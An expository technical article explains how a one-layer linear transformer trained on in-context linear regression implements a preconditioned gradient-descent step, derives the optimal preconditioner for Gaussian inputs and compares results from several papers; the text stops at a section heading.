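# One-layer linear transformers trained on in-context linear regression: convergence to preconditioned gradient descent

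## In-context linear regression and the one-layer linear transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. In-context learning is a trained transformer's ability to answer a new case of a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. How full-size language models do this is still hard to determine, but there is an exact answer for one very small transformer. It is a single attention layer without the softmax, its one nonlinear function, trained on prompts that each contain a different linear regression problem. The trained layer makes the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples, with the gradient multiplied by a fixed matrix called the preconditioner. Some theorems show that no other weights give the layer a smaller average error than the weights that implement this step, and others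 show that training reaches these weights from suitable starting weights.

The regression format goes back to Garg and colleagues, who in 2022 trained ordinary transformers on random instances of simple function classes. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, note that on linear functions those transformers predicted much as ordinary least squares would. The one-layer linear version is simple enough to analyze by hand, and theorists still use it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), for example, has the same single linear layer and the same kind of token.

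### The prompt, the layer and the training loss

Each prompt is one regression task. A hidden coefficient vector $w$, the task vector, is drawn from the Gaussian $N(0, I_d)$. The inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and a query input $x_q$ are drawn independently from $N(0,\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the input covariance, and the labels are $y_i = w^\top x_i$ without noise. The network gets the $N$ pairs and $x_q$, and has to predict $w^\top x_q$. Each prompt has a new $w$, so storing a particular $w$ in the weights doesn't help, and the network can reuse only a procedure for getting from examples to a prediction.

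The prompt enters the network as a matrix with one column, or token, per example:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_N & x_q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero at the bottom right stands in for the label that the network has to supply.

A standard attention layer multiplies the tokens by a key matrix $W^K$ and a query matrix $W^Q$, takes inner products between the results to score how relevant each token is to each other token, and passes the scores through the softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. It then adds up the tokens with those weights, after a value matrix $W^V$ and a projection matrix $W^P$ have transformed them. Linear self-attention omits the softmax. The four matrices then appear only in two products, $W^{KQ} = (W^K)^\top W^Q$ and $W^{PV} = W^P W^V$, and most of the theory treats each product as a single trainable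 matrix of size $(d+1)\times(d+1)$. With these merged weights the layer computes

$$f(E) = E + W^{PV} E \cdot \frac{E^\top W^{KQ} E}{N},$$

and its prediction $\hat y$ is the bottom-right entry of $f(E)$, the place where the zero was. Merging costs nothing in what the layer can compute, so long as the original factors are wide enough, though it can change the route that training takes.

Training lowers the squared error on the query. With finitely many prompts one would average over those prompts; the theory mostly takes the limit of infinitely many, the population loss

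$$L(W^{KQ},W^{PV}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - w^\top x_q)^2\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the task vector, the example inputs and the query. It also replaces gradient descent by gradient flow, the limit of infinitesimally small steps, in which the weights $\theta$ follow the differential equation $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. Both limits remove nuisances (sampling noise in one case, the step size in the other) and leave the geometry of the loss.

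"Gradient descent" refers to two different procedures here. One updates the layer's weights during training to reduce $L$. The other is the procedure that the trained layer, with its weights frozen, imitates on the examples in a single prompt.

### Half of the weights never matter

The bottom-right entry of $E$ is zero, so the first term of $f(E)$ adds nothing to the prediction. In the second term, that entry is the last row of $W^{PV}$, times $EE^\top/N$, times $W^{KQ}$, times the last column of $E$. The other rows of $W^{PV}$ affect only other rows of the output. And since the last column of $E$ is $(x_q, 0)$, its zero cancels the last column of $W^{KQ}$. Write the last row of $W^{PV}$ as $(p^\top, u)$, with $p$ a $d$-vector and $u$ a number, and the first $d$ columns of $W^{KQ}$ as a $d\times d$ block $U$ on top of a row $r^\top$. Then

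$$\hat y = \begin{pmatrix} p^\top & u\end{pmatrix} \frac{EE^\top}{N} \begin{pmatrix} U \\ r^\top \end{pmatrix} x_q .$$

This formula contains half of the layer's $2(d+1)^2$ weights. The rest have zero gradient throughout training, and Zhang and colleagues set them to zero. These weights can be ignored only because the prediction is a single entry read out after a single layer. In a deeper network, the next layer would use the other entries, so these weights would matter.

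### One gradient step, and the same step inside the layer

Leave the transformer aside for a moment and suppose someone wants to fit a coefficient vector $v$ to the prompt's examples by least squares. The loss and its gradient are

$$R(v) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (v^\top x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla R(v) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (v^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

At $v=0$ the gradient is $-g$, where $g = \frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i$ is the average of the inputs weighted by their labels. One step of size $\eta$ from zero therefore gives $v = \eta g$ and the prediction $\eta\, x_q^\top g$. A preconditioned step multiplies the gradient by a $d\times d$ matrix $A$ instead of the scalar $\eta$, which gives $v = Ag$ and the prediction $x_q^\top A g$.

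The matrix $A$ helps because a single step size usually cannot suit every input direction. Since the labels are $y_i = w^\top x_i$, the vector $g$ equals $\hat\Lambda w$, where $\hat\Lambda = \frac1N\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ is the sample covariance of the prompt. With many examples $\hat\Lambda$ approaches $\Lambda$, so a plain step of size 1 approaches $\Lambda w$, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is not close to $w$ unless $\Lambda$ is close to the identity. For example, if two input coordinates have variances $1$ and $\tfrac14$, and $w = (1,1)$, then $g$ is roughly $(1, \tfrac14)$. A step size of 1 leaves the second coefficient far too small, while a step size of 4 gives roughly $(4,1)$, which makes the first far too large. The matrix $A = \Lambda^{-1} = \mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ gets both approximately right. With a finite number of examples, the best choice is $\Gamma^{-1}$, where $\Gamma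 = (1+\frac1N)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N} I$. This tends to $\Lambda^{-1}$ as $N$ grows.

The matrix $A$ is the same for every prompt. Ordinary least squares would instead use $\hat\Lambda^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance of the prompt's examples, which one linear attention layer cannot compute. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) make the corresponding point for noisy labels in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. With noisy labels, the ideal predictor is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), which needs a matrix inverse, but the layer can only form a coefficient vector that is a low-degree polynomial in the examples.

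Now go back to the layer. The matrix in the middle of its prediction has four blocks,

$$\frac{EE^\top}{N} = \begin{pmatrix} \hat\Lambda + \frac1N x_q x_q^\top & g \\ g^\top & s \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i^2,$$

and the vector $g$ from the gradient step sits in the off-diagonal ones. Multiplying out gives

$$\hat y = x_q^\top\big(uU^\top + r p^\top\big)\, g \;+\; p^\top\Big(\hat\Lambda + \tfrac1N x_q x_q^\top\Big)U x_q \;+\; u\,s\; r^\top x_q .$$

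The first term already has the form of a preconditioned gradient step, with $A = uU^\top + rp^\top$. The second contains no labels at all. The third contains them only through their mean square, which is the same for a task vector $w$ and its opposite $-w$. If $p$ and $r$ are both zero, these last two terms vanish and the layer's output is

$$\hat y = x_q^\top A\, g, \qquad A = u\,U^\top,$$

which is the preconditioned step exactly. For the plain step, put $U = I$ and $u = \eta$.

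Read as attention, the formula predicts by averaging the examples' contributions $u y_i$, each weighted by $x_i^\top U x_q$, a score of how closely example $i$ resembles the query. This is consistent with the gradient-descent description because, for a linear model, a gradient step from zero is a similarity-weighted sum of labels. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any $k$, a stack of $k$ layers with this pattern of zeros carries out $k$ preconditioned steps, each with its own matrix. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, starts from the same reduction to study stacks whose layers all share their weights.

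The identity depends on the token format, because the products $y_i x_i$ appear in $EE^\top$ only when $x_i$ and $y_i$ share a column. If inputs and labels were separate tokens, as they more or less are in text, an earlier step would have to combine each pair. The identity also gives only one choice of weights. It does not imply that training makes $p$ and $r$ zero, or that the two extra terms cannot help.

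### Rescaling, and why the loss is not convex

Multiplying $W^{PV}$ by any nonzero number $c$ and $W^{KQ}$ by $1/c$ leaves every prediction unchanged, because each term in the formula for $\hat y$ contains one factor from each matrix. Each optimal setting of the weights therefore lies on a curve of equally good ones, and a theorem that specifies "the" global minimum (a setting with the lowest possible loss) does so only up to this rescaling. Comparing trained weights with a formula requires fixing the scale first.

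The symmetry also gives a short proof that the population loss is not convex. Taking $c=-1$ shows that the weights $\theta$ and $-\theta$ make identical predictions and so have the same loss. Their midpoint is the all-zero weights, which predict zero for every query. If the loss were convex, its value at the midpoint would be no higher than its value at $\theta$. This would hold for every $\theta$, so no weights could do better than always predicting zero, but many do.

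The one-dimensional case shows the shape of the loss. Let the inputs have variance 1, take $N=10$ and keep $p=r=0$, so that only $u$ and $U$ remain. The population loss is $\tfrac12(1.2\,a^2 - 2a + 1)$ with $a = uU$. Its minimum, about 0.083, occurs wherever $uU = 1/1.2$, for instance at $u=U\approx 0.91$ and $u=U\approx -0.91$. At the origin the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is also zero, so gradient flow that starts there stays there. The origin is a saddle point because the loss falls if $u$ and $U$ move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move with opposite signs.

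The name "linear attention" is misleading because it refers only to the missing softmax. The layer's output is a cubic polynomial in the tokens, and it depends on the weights through a product of two unknowns, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the output of a two-layer linear network. This product makes the squared loss non-convex. Ahn and colleagues list non-convexity, which is present even with a single layer, as one of the two main obstacles to analysis. In *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025), simplifying assumptions reduce the attention weights to one effective $d\times d$ matrix. The prediction is linear in that matrix, so the squared loss is a convex quadratic.

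### The layer built by hand and the layer found by training

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) first linked this layer to gradient descent by constructing weights that perform one plain gradient step. The key and query matrices keep $x$ and drop $y$, the value matrix keeps the label with its sign reversed, and the projection multiplies by $\eta/N$. The layer acts on every token, replacing each example's label with its residual, which is the label minus the updated model's prediction. The next gradient step can be computed from these residuals, so the same layer can be stacked to perform more steps. The query token has a zero in place of a label, which the layer changes to minus the prediction, and a final sign flip recovers the prediction.

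They then trained a single layer from small random weights. Each task had ten examples in ten dimensions, with input coordinates uniform on $(-1,1)$, a Gaussian task vector and no noise. They used Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent, with 2,048 fresh tasks at every step. For comparison, they took one step of gradient descent from zero, with the step size tuned on 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, and over five random seeds, the trained layer and the gradient descent step had the same loss and almost the same predictions. Their implied coefficient vectors, obtained by differentiating the prediction with respect to the query, were also almost perfectly aligned.

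Similar predictions can come from different computations, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights with the construction. They divided the trained $W^{KQ}$ by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied $W^{PV}$ by the same number. The resulting matrices visually matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When the inputs or task vectors were enlarged beyond the training range, the layer and the gradient step got worse together. Both diverged when applied repeatedly, but with the update damped by a factor of 0.75, both improved steadily for 50 repetitions.

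This is strong evidence for a narrow claim. With independent coordinates of equal variance, symmetry makes the best preconditioner a multiple of the identity, so the experiment could not distinguish a preconditioned step from a plain one. Some of the ten training runs with different seeds made almost no progress for a long stretch, then dropped suddenly to the loss of gradient descent, reported as 0.2. Adding a second attention head (a parallel copy of the attention computation with its own weights) eliminated these plateaus. The paper does not fully explain them, but the saddle at the origin is a plausible cause, since the initial weights had a standard deviation of only 0.002.

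Another experiment used separate tokens for inputs and labels, with a two-layer network. The network reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Before the loss fell, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token, as one would expect if it were copying each label next to its input. Attempts to train the network without a softmax in the first layer failed. The one-layer theory assumes that this copying has already happened.

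The later papers use the same layer with different conventions. Ahn and colleagues mask the query token out of the sum and put minus signs in the weights and the readout. Mahankali and colleagues omit both the query token and the factor $1/N$, and add label noise and a separate output vector. Zhang and colleagues include the query token, as in the formulas above. When $p=0$, the extra term $x_q x_q^\top/N$ drops out, and the weights can absorb the remaining differences, which are constants.

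Von Oswald and colleagues supposed that a gradient step is the best one such layer can do, given how little a single layer can compute, but they had no proof. The evidence that training finds this step was also limited to a handful of successful runs, and the loss has a saddle at the origin and a curve of minima. In 2023 Ahn and colleagues and Mahankali and colleagues studied whether the step is optimal by deriving the global minimum of the population loss, and Zhang and colleagues studied whether training finds it by showing that gradient flow converges to that minimum.

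## The best preconditioner, derived for Gaussian inputs

With $p$ and $r$ set to zero, the layer predicts $x_q^\top A g$, where $g = \frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i$, and only the matrix $A$ remains to be chosen. The average error is a quadratic function of $A$ whose coefficients depend only on second and fourth moments of the inputs, so we can find the best $A$ by setting the derivative to zero. This solution is also optimal over all weights of the layer, but showing that requires a further proof.

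### The error as a function of A

Without label noise $g = \hat\Lambda w$, so the layer's error on the query is

$$x_q^\top A\hat\Lambda w - x_q^\top w = x_q^\top (A\hat\Lambda - I)\,w .$$

Square this and average over $w$ first. Since $w$ has identity covariance, the result is $x_q^\top (A\hat\Lambda - I)(A\hat\Lambda - I)^\top x_q$. Averaging over the query then puts $\Lambda$ in place of $x_q x_q^\top$, and averaging over the examples gives

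$$\mathcal E(A) = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Lambda A\,\mathbb E[\hat\Lambda^2]A^\top\big) - 2\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda A\Lambda) + \operatorname{tr}\Lambda .$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the expected squared error, twice the population loss $L$. The last term, $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$, is the error of predicting zero for every query. We simplified the middle term using $\mathbb E[\hat\Lambda]=\Lambda$, so only $\mathbb E[\hat\Lambda^2]$ remains to be computed. Ott makes the same reduction for stacks of any depth, replacing the single factor $A\hat\Lambda - I$ with a product of similar factors, one per layer.

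### The fourth moments and the solution

$\hat\Lambda^2$ is the double sum $\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} x_i x_i^\top x_j x_j^\top$. In $N(N-1)$ of the terms, $i \neq j$, so the two examples are independent and the expectation of $x_i x_i^\top x_j x_j^\top$ is $\Lambda^2$. In the other $N$ terms, $i = j$ and the expectation is $\mathbb E[\|x\|^2 xx^\top]$.

To compute that, choose coordinates in which $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$. The coordinates of a Gaussian vector are then independent. The off-diagonal entries of $\mathbb E[\|x\|^2xx^\top]$ vanish, since flipping the sign of one coordinate leaves the distribution alone but reverses the entry. The $j$-th diagonal entry is $\sum_k \mathbb E[x_k^2x_j^2]$. Each $k\neq j$ contributes $\lambda_k\lambda_j$, and $k=j$ contributes $3\lambda_j^2$, because a Gaussian's fourth moment is three times its squared variance.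 The total is $\lambda_j\operatorname{tr}\Lambda + 2\lambda_j^2$, or in matrix form $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\Lambda + 2\Lambda^2$. Therefore

$$\mathbb E[\hat\Lambda^2] = \frac{N-1}{N}\Lambda^2 + \frac1N\big(2\Lambda^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\Lambda\big) = \Big[\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}I\Big]\Lambda = \Gamma\Lambda .$$

The gradient of $\mathcal E$ is now $2\Lambda A\Gamma\Lambda - 2\Lambda^2$. If $\Lambda$ is invertible, setting the gradient to zero and cancelling a $\Lambda$ on each side leaves $A\Gamma = I$, so

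$$A = \Gamma^{-1}.$$

(If the inputs never vary in some direction, the part of $A$ that acts on that direction has no effect and can be anything.) Completing the square confirms that this is the only minimum and shows what any other matrix costs:

$$\mathcal E(A) = \mathcal E(\Gamma^{-1}) + \operatorname{tr}\!\big[\Lambda\,(A-\Gamma^{-1})\,\Gamma\Lambda\,(A-\Gamma^{-1})^\top\big].$$

The second term is positive unless $A=\Gamma^{-1}$.

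This is the preconditioner in Theorem 1 of Ahn and colleagues, who write it through eigenvalues. If $\Lambda = V\operatorname{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d)V^\top$ with $V$ orthogonal, their matrix is

$$V\operatorname{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i + \frac1N\sum_k\lambda_k}\right)V^\top ,$$

which is $\Gamma^{-1}$. When $\Lambda = I$ it reduces to the number $\frac{N}{N+d+1}$ times the identity, so the best preconditioned step is a plain gradient step with that step size. Ott reaches the same number from the Wishart distribution, the known law of $N\hat\Lambda$ for Gaussian inputs.

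Ott points out that Ahn and colleagues' general lemma, which equates layers with gradient steps, omits a transpose on the preconditioner. The omission has no effect here because $\Gamma^{-1}$ is symmetric. But this symmetry is a result of the calculation and can fail in deeper networks. Ott proves that, in two dimensions, if two layers must share one matrix, the best matrix has a rotational (skew-symmetric) part once the prompt has 15 or more examples.

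The derivation uses the Gaussian assumption only to compute the fourth moment. For any zero-mean inputs with finite fourth moments, the same steps give $A = \Lambda\,\mathbb E[\hat\Lambda^2]^{-1}$. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1 and fourth moment $m$, then $A$ is the identity divided by $1+\frac{m+d-2}{N}$. Gaussian inputs have $m=3$, coin flips between $-1$ and $1$ have $m=1$, and heavy-tailed inputs have larger $m$, which makes the best step smaller. When $d$ is large, these differences in $m$ have little effect unless the tails are very heavy.

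### Why the step is smaller than the inverse covariance

It helps to rewrite $\Gamma$ as $\Lambda + \frac1N(\Lambda + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)I)$. The first part is the true covariance. The second comes from the scatter of $\hat\Lambda$ around it from prompt to prompt, and it vanishes as $N$ grows. The error splits in the same way:

$$\mathcal E(A) = \operatorname{tr}\!\big[\Lambda(A\Lambda - I)(A\Lambda-I)^\top\big] + \frac1N\operatorname{tr}\!\big[\Lambda A\big(\Lambda^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\Lambda\big)A^\top\big].$$

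The first term is the error that would remain if every prompt's sample covariance were exactly $\Lambda$. Setting $A=\Lambda^{-1}$ makes it zero. The second term is the error added by the sample covariance's scatter around $\Lambda$, and it grows with the square of $A$. At $A=\Lambda^{-1}$ it equals $(d+1)\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)/N$, so with fewer than $d+1$ examples, the inverse-covariance step does worse than always predicting zero. This includes the case of exactly $d$ noiseless examples, from which ordinary least squares recovers $w$ exactly.

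$\Gamma^{-1}$ accepts some of the first error to reduce the second. Averaged over prompts, its estimate recovers only a fraction of the true coefficient along the $i$-th eigenvector of $\Lambda$:

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\big(1+\frac1N\big)\lambda_i+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}} = \frac{N}{N+1+\operatorname{tr}\Lambda/\lambda_i}.$$

The ratio $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda/\lambda_i$ equals $d$ when all directions have the same variance, and is larger than $d$ for directions with below-average variance. The layer shrinks those directions the most and needs the most examples before it stops shrinking them.

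Ahn and colleagues call the trace term a regulariser and compare it to structural risk minimisation, which sets the strength of regularisation by the sample size. They add that the term matters more when the inputs have high variance, but this is true only of its absolute size. Multiplying every input by 10 increases both terms of $\Gamma$ by a factor of 100, so the recovered fraction stays the same. In the noiseless problem, a direction's variance affects this fraction only through its share of the total variance.

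### A worked example

Take two input coordinates with variances 4 and 1, ten examples per prompt, no noise, and $w$ from $N(0,I)$. The trace is 5, so

$$\Gamma = 1.1\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4.9&0\\0&1.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a diagonal matrix $A$ with entries $a$ and $b$, the error formula becomes

$$\mathcal E = (78.4\,a^2 - 32\,a + 4) + (1.6\,b^2 - 2\,b + 1),$$

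one bracket per coordinate. The table compares several choices.

| Predictor | Multipliers $a$, $b$ | Error, variance-4 coordinate | Error, variance-1 coordinate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0, 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Inverse covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$ | 0.25, 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Best single step size | 0.2125, 0.2125 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 1.39 |
| Best preconditioner $\Gamma^{-1}$ | 0.204, 0.625 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 1.11 |
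| Ordinary least squares | $\hat\Lambda^{-1}$, new for each prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plain step of size 1, incidentally, has an error of 51, ten times that of predicting zero.

Surprisingly, the best single step size beats the inverse covariance, because ten examples are too few for the long-prompt limit to be a good guide. The inverse covariance takes full-length steps in both directions, so the scatter of $\hat\Lambda$ adds error in both. The best single step size is close to the ideal value for the strong coordinate and makes little progress on the weak one, which contributes little to the loss.

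That ordering reverses with 12 or more examples. With 100, the inverse covariance has an error of 0.15, almost the same as $\Gamma^{-1}$, while the best single step size still has an error of 0.65 and can never get below about 0.55. Of the preconditioners compared here, only $\Gamma^{-1}$ both gives each direction its own step length and shortens all the steps when examples are few.

The layer's error is 1.11 rather than 0 because it uses one fixed matrix for all prompts. This comparison is the least favourable possible for the layer, since least squares can recover $w$ exactly when the labels have no noise. The gap also closes slowly, with the layer's error falling roughly as $(d+1)\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)/N$ for large $N$. The example uses the same $\Lambda$ in every prompt. If the covariance changed between prompts, the layer would still have to use one $A$ for all of them.

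### Tasks with unequal coefficients, and noisy labels

Suppose now that the task vector comes from $N(0,\Sigma_w)$ with an invertible covariance $\Sigma_w$, and that each label carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Then $g = \hat\Lambda w + \frac1N\sum_i\varepsilon_i x_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in the $i$-th label. Setting the gradient of the error to zero gives $\Lambda A\,\mathbb E[gg^\top] = \Lambda\,\mathbb E[wg^\top]$, hence

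$$A = \mathbb E[wg^\top]\;\mathbb E[gg^\top]^{-1}.$$

This is the textbook formula for the best linear prediction of one random vector from another, so the best preconditioner is the coefficient from regressing $w$ on $g$ across prompts. The $\Lambda$ from the query has cancelled, so the best $A$ doesn't depend on how queries are distributed, as long as they are independent of the examples and span every direction.

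The first factor is $\Sigma_w\Lambda$. For the second, the earlier moment calculation goes through with $\Sigma_w$ in the middle:

$$\mathbb E[gg^\top] = \Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda\Sigma_w\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda\Sigma_w)+\sigma^2}{N}\,\Lambda .$$

Combining the two,

$$A = \Sigma_w\Big[\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda\Sigma_w + cI\Big]^{-1} = \Big[\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda + c\,\Sigma_w^{-1}\Big]^{-1},\qquad c = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda\Sigma_w)+\sigma^2}{N}.$$

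With $\Sigma_w = I$ and $\sigma=0$ this is $\Gamma^{-1}$ again.

Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, prove a formula that looks different. They write $\Sigma = \Lambda^{1/2}\Sigma_w\Lambda^{1/2}$ and $M = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \sigma^2$, and their optimal matrix is

$$W_\star = \Lambda^{-1/2}\big((N+1)I + M\Sigma^{-1}\big)^{-1}\Lambda^{-1/2}.$$

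Moving the outer factors inside the inverse turns this into $\big((N+1)\Lambda + M\Sigma_w^{-1}\big)^{-1}$, which is $A/N$. The factor of $N$ comes from their summing over the examples, whereas $g$ is defined as an average. Their formula for the smallest error gives 1.11 for the two-coordinate example, as expected.

The second form of $A$ invites a comparison with the ideal predictor, ridge regression, which for these tasks estimates $w$ as

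$$\Big[\hat\Lambda + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Sigma_w^{-1}\Big]^{-1} g .$$

The layer's matrix has the same form, with two substitutions. A slightly inflated population covariance, $(1+\frac1N)\Lambda$, replaces the prompt's own covariance, and the total variance of a label, $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda\Sigma_w)+\sigma^2$, replaces the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The layer therefore regularises as heavily as ridge regression would if all of the label variance were noise.

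For this reason, a modest amount of real noise hardly changes the best preconditioner or its error. In the worked example, adding noise of variance 1 raises $c$ from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the best multipliers from 0.204 and 0.625 to 0.200 and 0.588. The error in predicting $w^\top x_q$ rises from 1.11 to 1.21. The same noise raises the error of ordinary least squares from 0 to 0.29, which is still far lower.

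The preconditioner depends on the task covariance through $\Sigma_w^{-1}$. Along directions where the training tasks' coefficients vary little, $\Sigma_w^{-1}$ is large and the gradient step is short. The trained weights therefore encode information about which coefficients tend to be large, as well as about the inputs.

Li and colleagues' error formula depends on $\Lambda$ and $\Sigma_w$ only through the fused matrix $\Sigma$. Inputs with variances 4 and 1 and equal coefficient variances therefore give the same error, 1.11, as inputs with equal variances and coefficients with variances 4 and 1. The best preconditioners differ, with multipliers of 0.204 and 0.625 in the first case and 0.816 and 0.625 in the second. The formula also implies that, for a given total label variance, noise level and prompt length, the error is largest when $\Sigma$ has equal eigenvalues. An uneven spectrum concentrates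 the signal in a few directions, which the model can estimate more accurately from ten examples.

Li and colleagues checked the formula by training the layer in 20 dimensions with none of its weights fixed at zero. In each setting, they trained 20 models from different starting weights, using Adam for 10,000 iterations on batches of 128 prompts, and kept the lowest test error. With noise variance up to 0.3 times the dimension, the lowest errors lay on the theoretical curves. The same was true for correlated task coefficients, though there they trained more than 20 models to make sure of finding the optimum. Keeping the best run is a fair way to test a formula for the minimum, but it doesn't show how often training reaches that minimum.

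### How the two theorems of 2023 fit together

Ahn and colleagues' one-layer theorem has the preconditioner $\Gamma^{-1}$. Mahankali and colleagues, in their Theorem 2, have a multiple of $\Lambda^{-1}$ at any prompt length, with no trace term. Both are right. The difference is in the tasks: Ahn and colleagues take $w$ from $N(0,I)$, and Mahankali and colleagues, who point out the discrepancy in a footnote, take it from $N(0,\Lambda^{-1})$. Put $\Sigma_w=\Lambda^{-1}$ into the general formula. Then $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda\Sigma_w)=d$, both terms in the bracket become multiples of $\Lambda$, and

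$$A = \frac{N}{N+d+1+\sigma^2}\,\Lambda^{-1}.$$

Mahankali and colleagues leave the multiple as a ratio of two expectations,

$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb E\big[\vec y^\top X(X^\top X+\sigma^2\Lambda)^{-1}X^\top\vec y\,\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\vec y^\top X\Lambda^{-1}X^\top\vec y\,\big]},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $\vec y$ lists the labels. It can be evaluated. In the numerator, $(X^\top X+\sigma^2\Lambda)^{-1}X^\top\vec y$ is the ridge estimate, which for this Gaussian problem is the conditional mean of $w$ given the examples. Replacing it by $w$ therefore leaves the expectation unchanged, and what remains is $\mathbb E[w^\top X^\top Xw]=Nd$. The denominator is $Nd(N+d+1+\sigma^2)$, by the same fourth moments as before. So $\eta = 1/(N+d+1+\sigma^2)$, which agrees with $A$ once the missing factor of $1/N$ in their sum over examples is restored.

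A change of coordinates explains why the trace term disappears. Let $u = \Lambda^{-1/2}x$ and $w' = \Lambda^{1/2}w$. Then $w^\top x = w'^\top u$, and both $u$ and $w'$ have identity covariance, so the problem is isotropic in the new coordinates. Ott states that if $\Lambda = LL^\top$, a matrix $A$ has the same error in the original problem as $L^\top AL$ has in the isotropic one. Without noise, the isotropic optimum is $\frac{N}{N+d+1}I$, and solving $L^\top AL = \frac{N}{N+d+1}I$ gives $A = \frac{N}{N+d+1}\Lambda^{-1}$.

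Ahn and colleagues use the same task distribution for their multi-layer theorems, and remark that the trade-off with statistical robustness is then absent. It is absent between directions, because a coordinate of variance $\lambda_i$ has a coefficient of variance $1/\lambda_i$, so each direction contributes equally to the labels and none needs more shrinkage than another. But the layer still shrinks all of them by the factor $\frac{N}{N+d+1+\sigma^2}$. With variances 4 and 1 and ten noiseless examples, the factor is 10/13 and the best multipliers are 0.192 and 0.769.

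Which assumption is more natural depends on where the inputs come from. If the scale of each input is an accident of the units or basis used to record it, then an input with large values should have a small coefficient, which $\Sigma_w=\Lambda^{-1}$ describes. Ahn and colleagues motivate the assumption this way and consider such distorted inputs common in practice. If the inputs that vary most also do most to determine the label, $\Sigma_w = I$ is closer. The choice determines whether a trained layer should have $\Lambda^{-1}$ or $\Gamma^{-1}$ in its weights, and the two differ a lot when prompts are short.

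### Narrow layers, and examples that depend on the query

The derivation let $A$ be any $d\times d$ matrix. If the key and query matrices pass through a narrow bottleneck of width $r<d$, then $A$ has rank at most $r$. Li and colleagues solve this case for symmetric matrices. The best one keeps the $r$ largest eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, treats those directions as before and ignores the others, and its error, counting noise in the query's label, is

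$$M - \sum_{i=1}^r\frac{N s_i^2}{(N+1)s_i+M},$$

where $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. In the two-coordinate example a rank-one layer has an error of 1.73: 0.73 from the strong coordinate and all of the weak coordinate's 1.00. That is worse than the best single step size, so here a crude step in both directions is better than an ideal step in one.

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) studies a close parallel, in which the layer receives the prompt already condensed into the task vector plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance $\tau^2$. The best layer of limited rank keeps the top eigenvectors of the task covariance, shrunk according to the noise. For a task variance of $s$, the shrinkage factor is $s/(s+\tau^2)$. The regression layer with isotropic inputs has the same form, with $(s+M)/N$ in place of $\tau^2$. The regression layer's effective noise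 grows with the signal because the scatter of $\hat\Lambda$ multiplies $w$.

Independence between the examples and the query is another assumption that Li and colleagues relax. They model retrieval, in which a system picks examples that resemble the query, by giving each input a correlation $\alpha$ with $x_q$, coordinate by coordinate, while its overall covariance stays at the identity. Let $\kappa = \alpha^2d+1$. In high dimension, with $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt d$ and at least on the order of $d$ examples, they obtain

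$$A \approx \frac{N}{\kappa N+d+\sigma^2}\,I ,$$

and an error equal to that of the independent problem with $\kappa N$ examples in place of $N$. The gain is large for a weak resemblance. In 100 dimensions a correlation of 0.1 gives $\kappa=2$, as good as doubling the length of the prompt. With 100 noiseless examples the error falls from about 50 to about 33, and the best step size falls from about 1/2 to about 1/3, since similar inputs have larger inner products with the query and a full-size step would overshoot. The query no longer drops out of the formula for $A$, as it did when it was independent of the examples.

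All of these matrices multiply $g$, which weights every example equally. This is optimal when the examples are interchangeable. Li and colleagues also trained a one-layer model called H3, which mixes tokens with a learned convolution and can weight examples by position. They prove that for interchangeable examples, its lowest error equals that of the linear attention layer. When they made the task vector drift from one value to another over the prompt, H3 predicted better than linear attention.

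## Why no other setting of the weights does better

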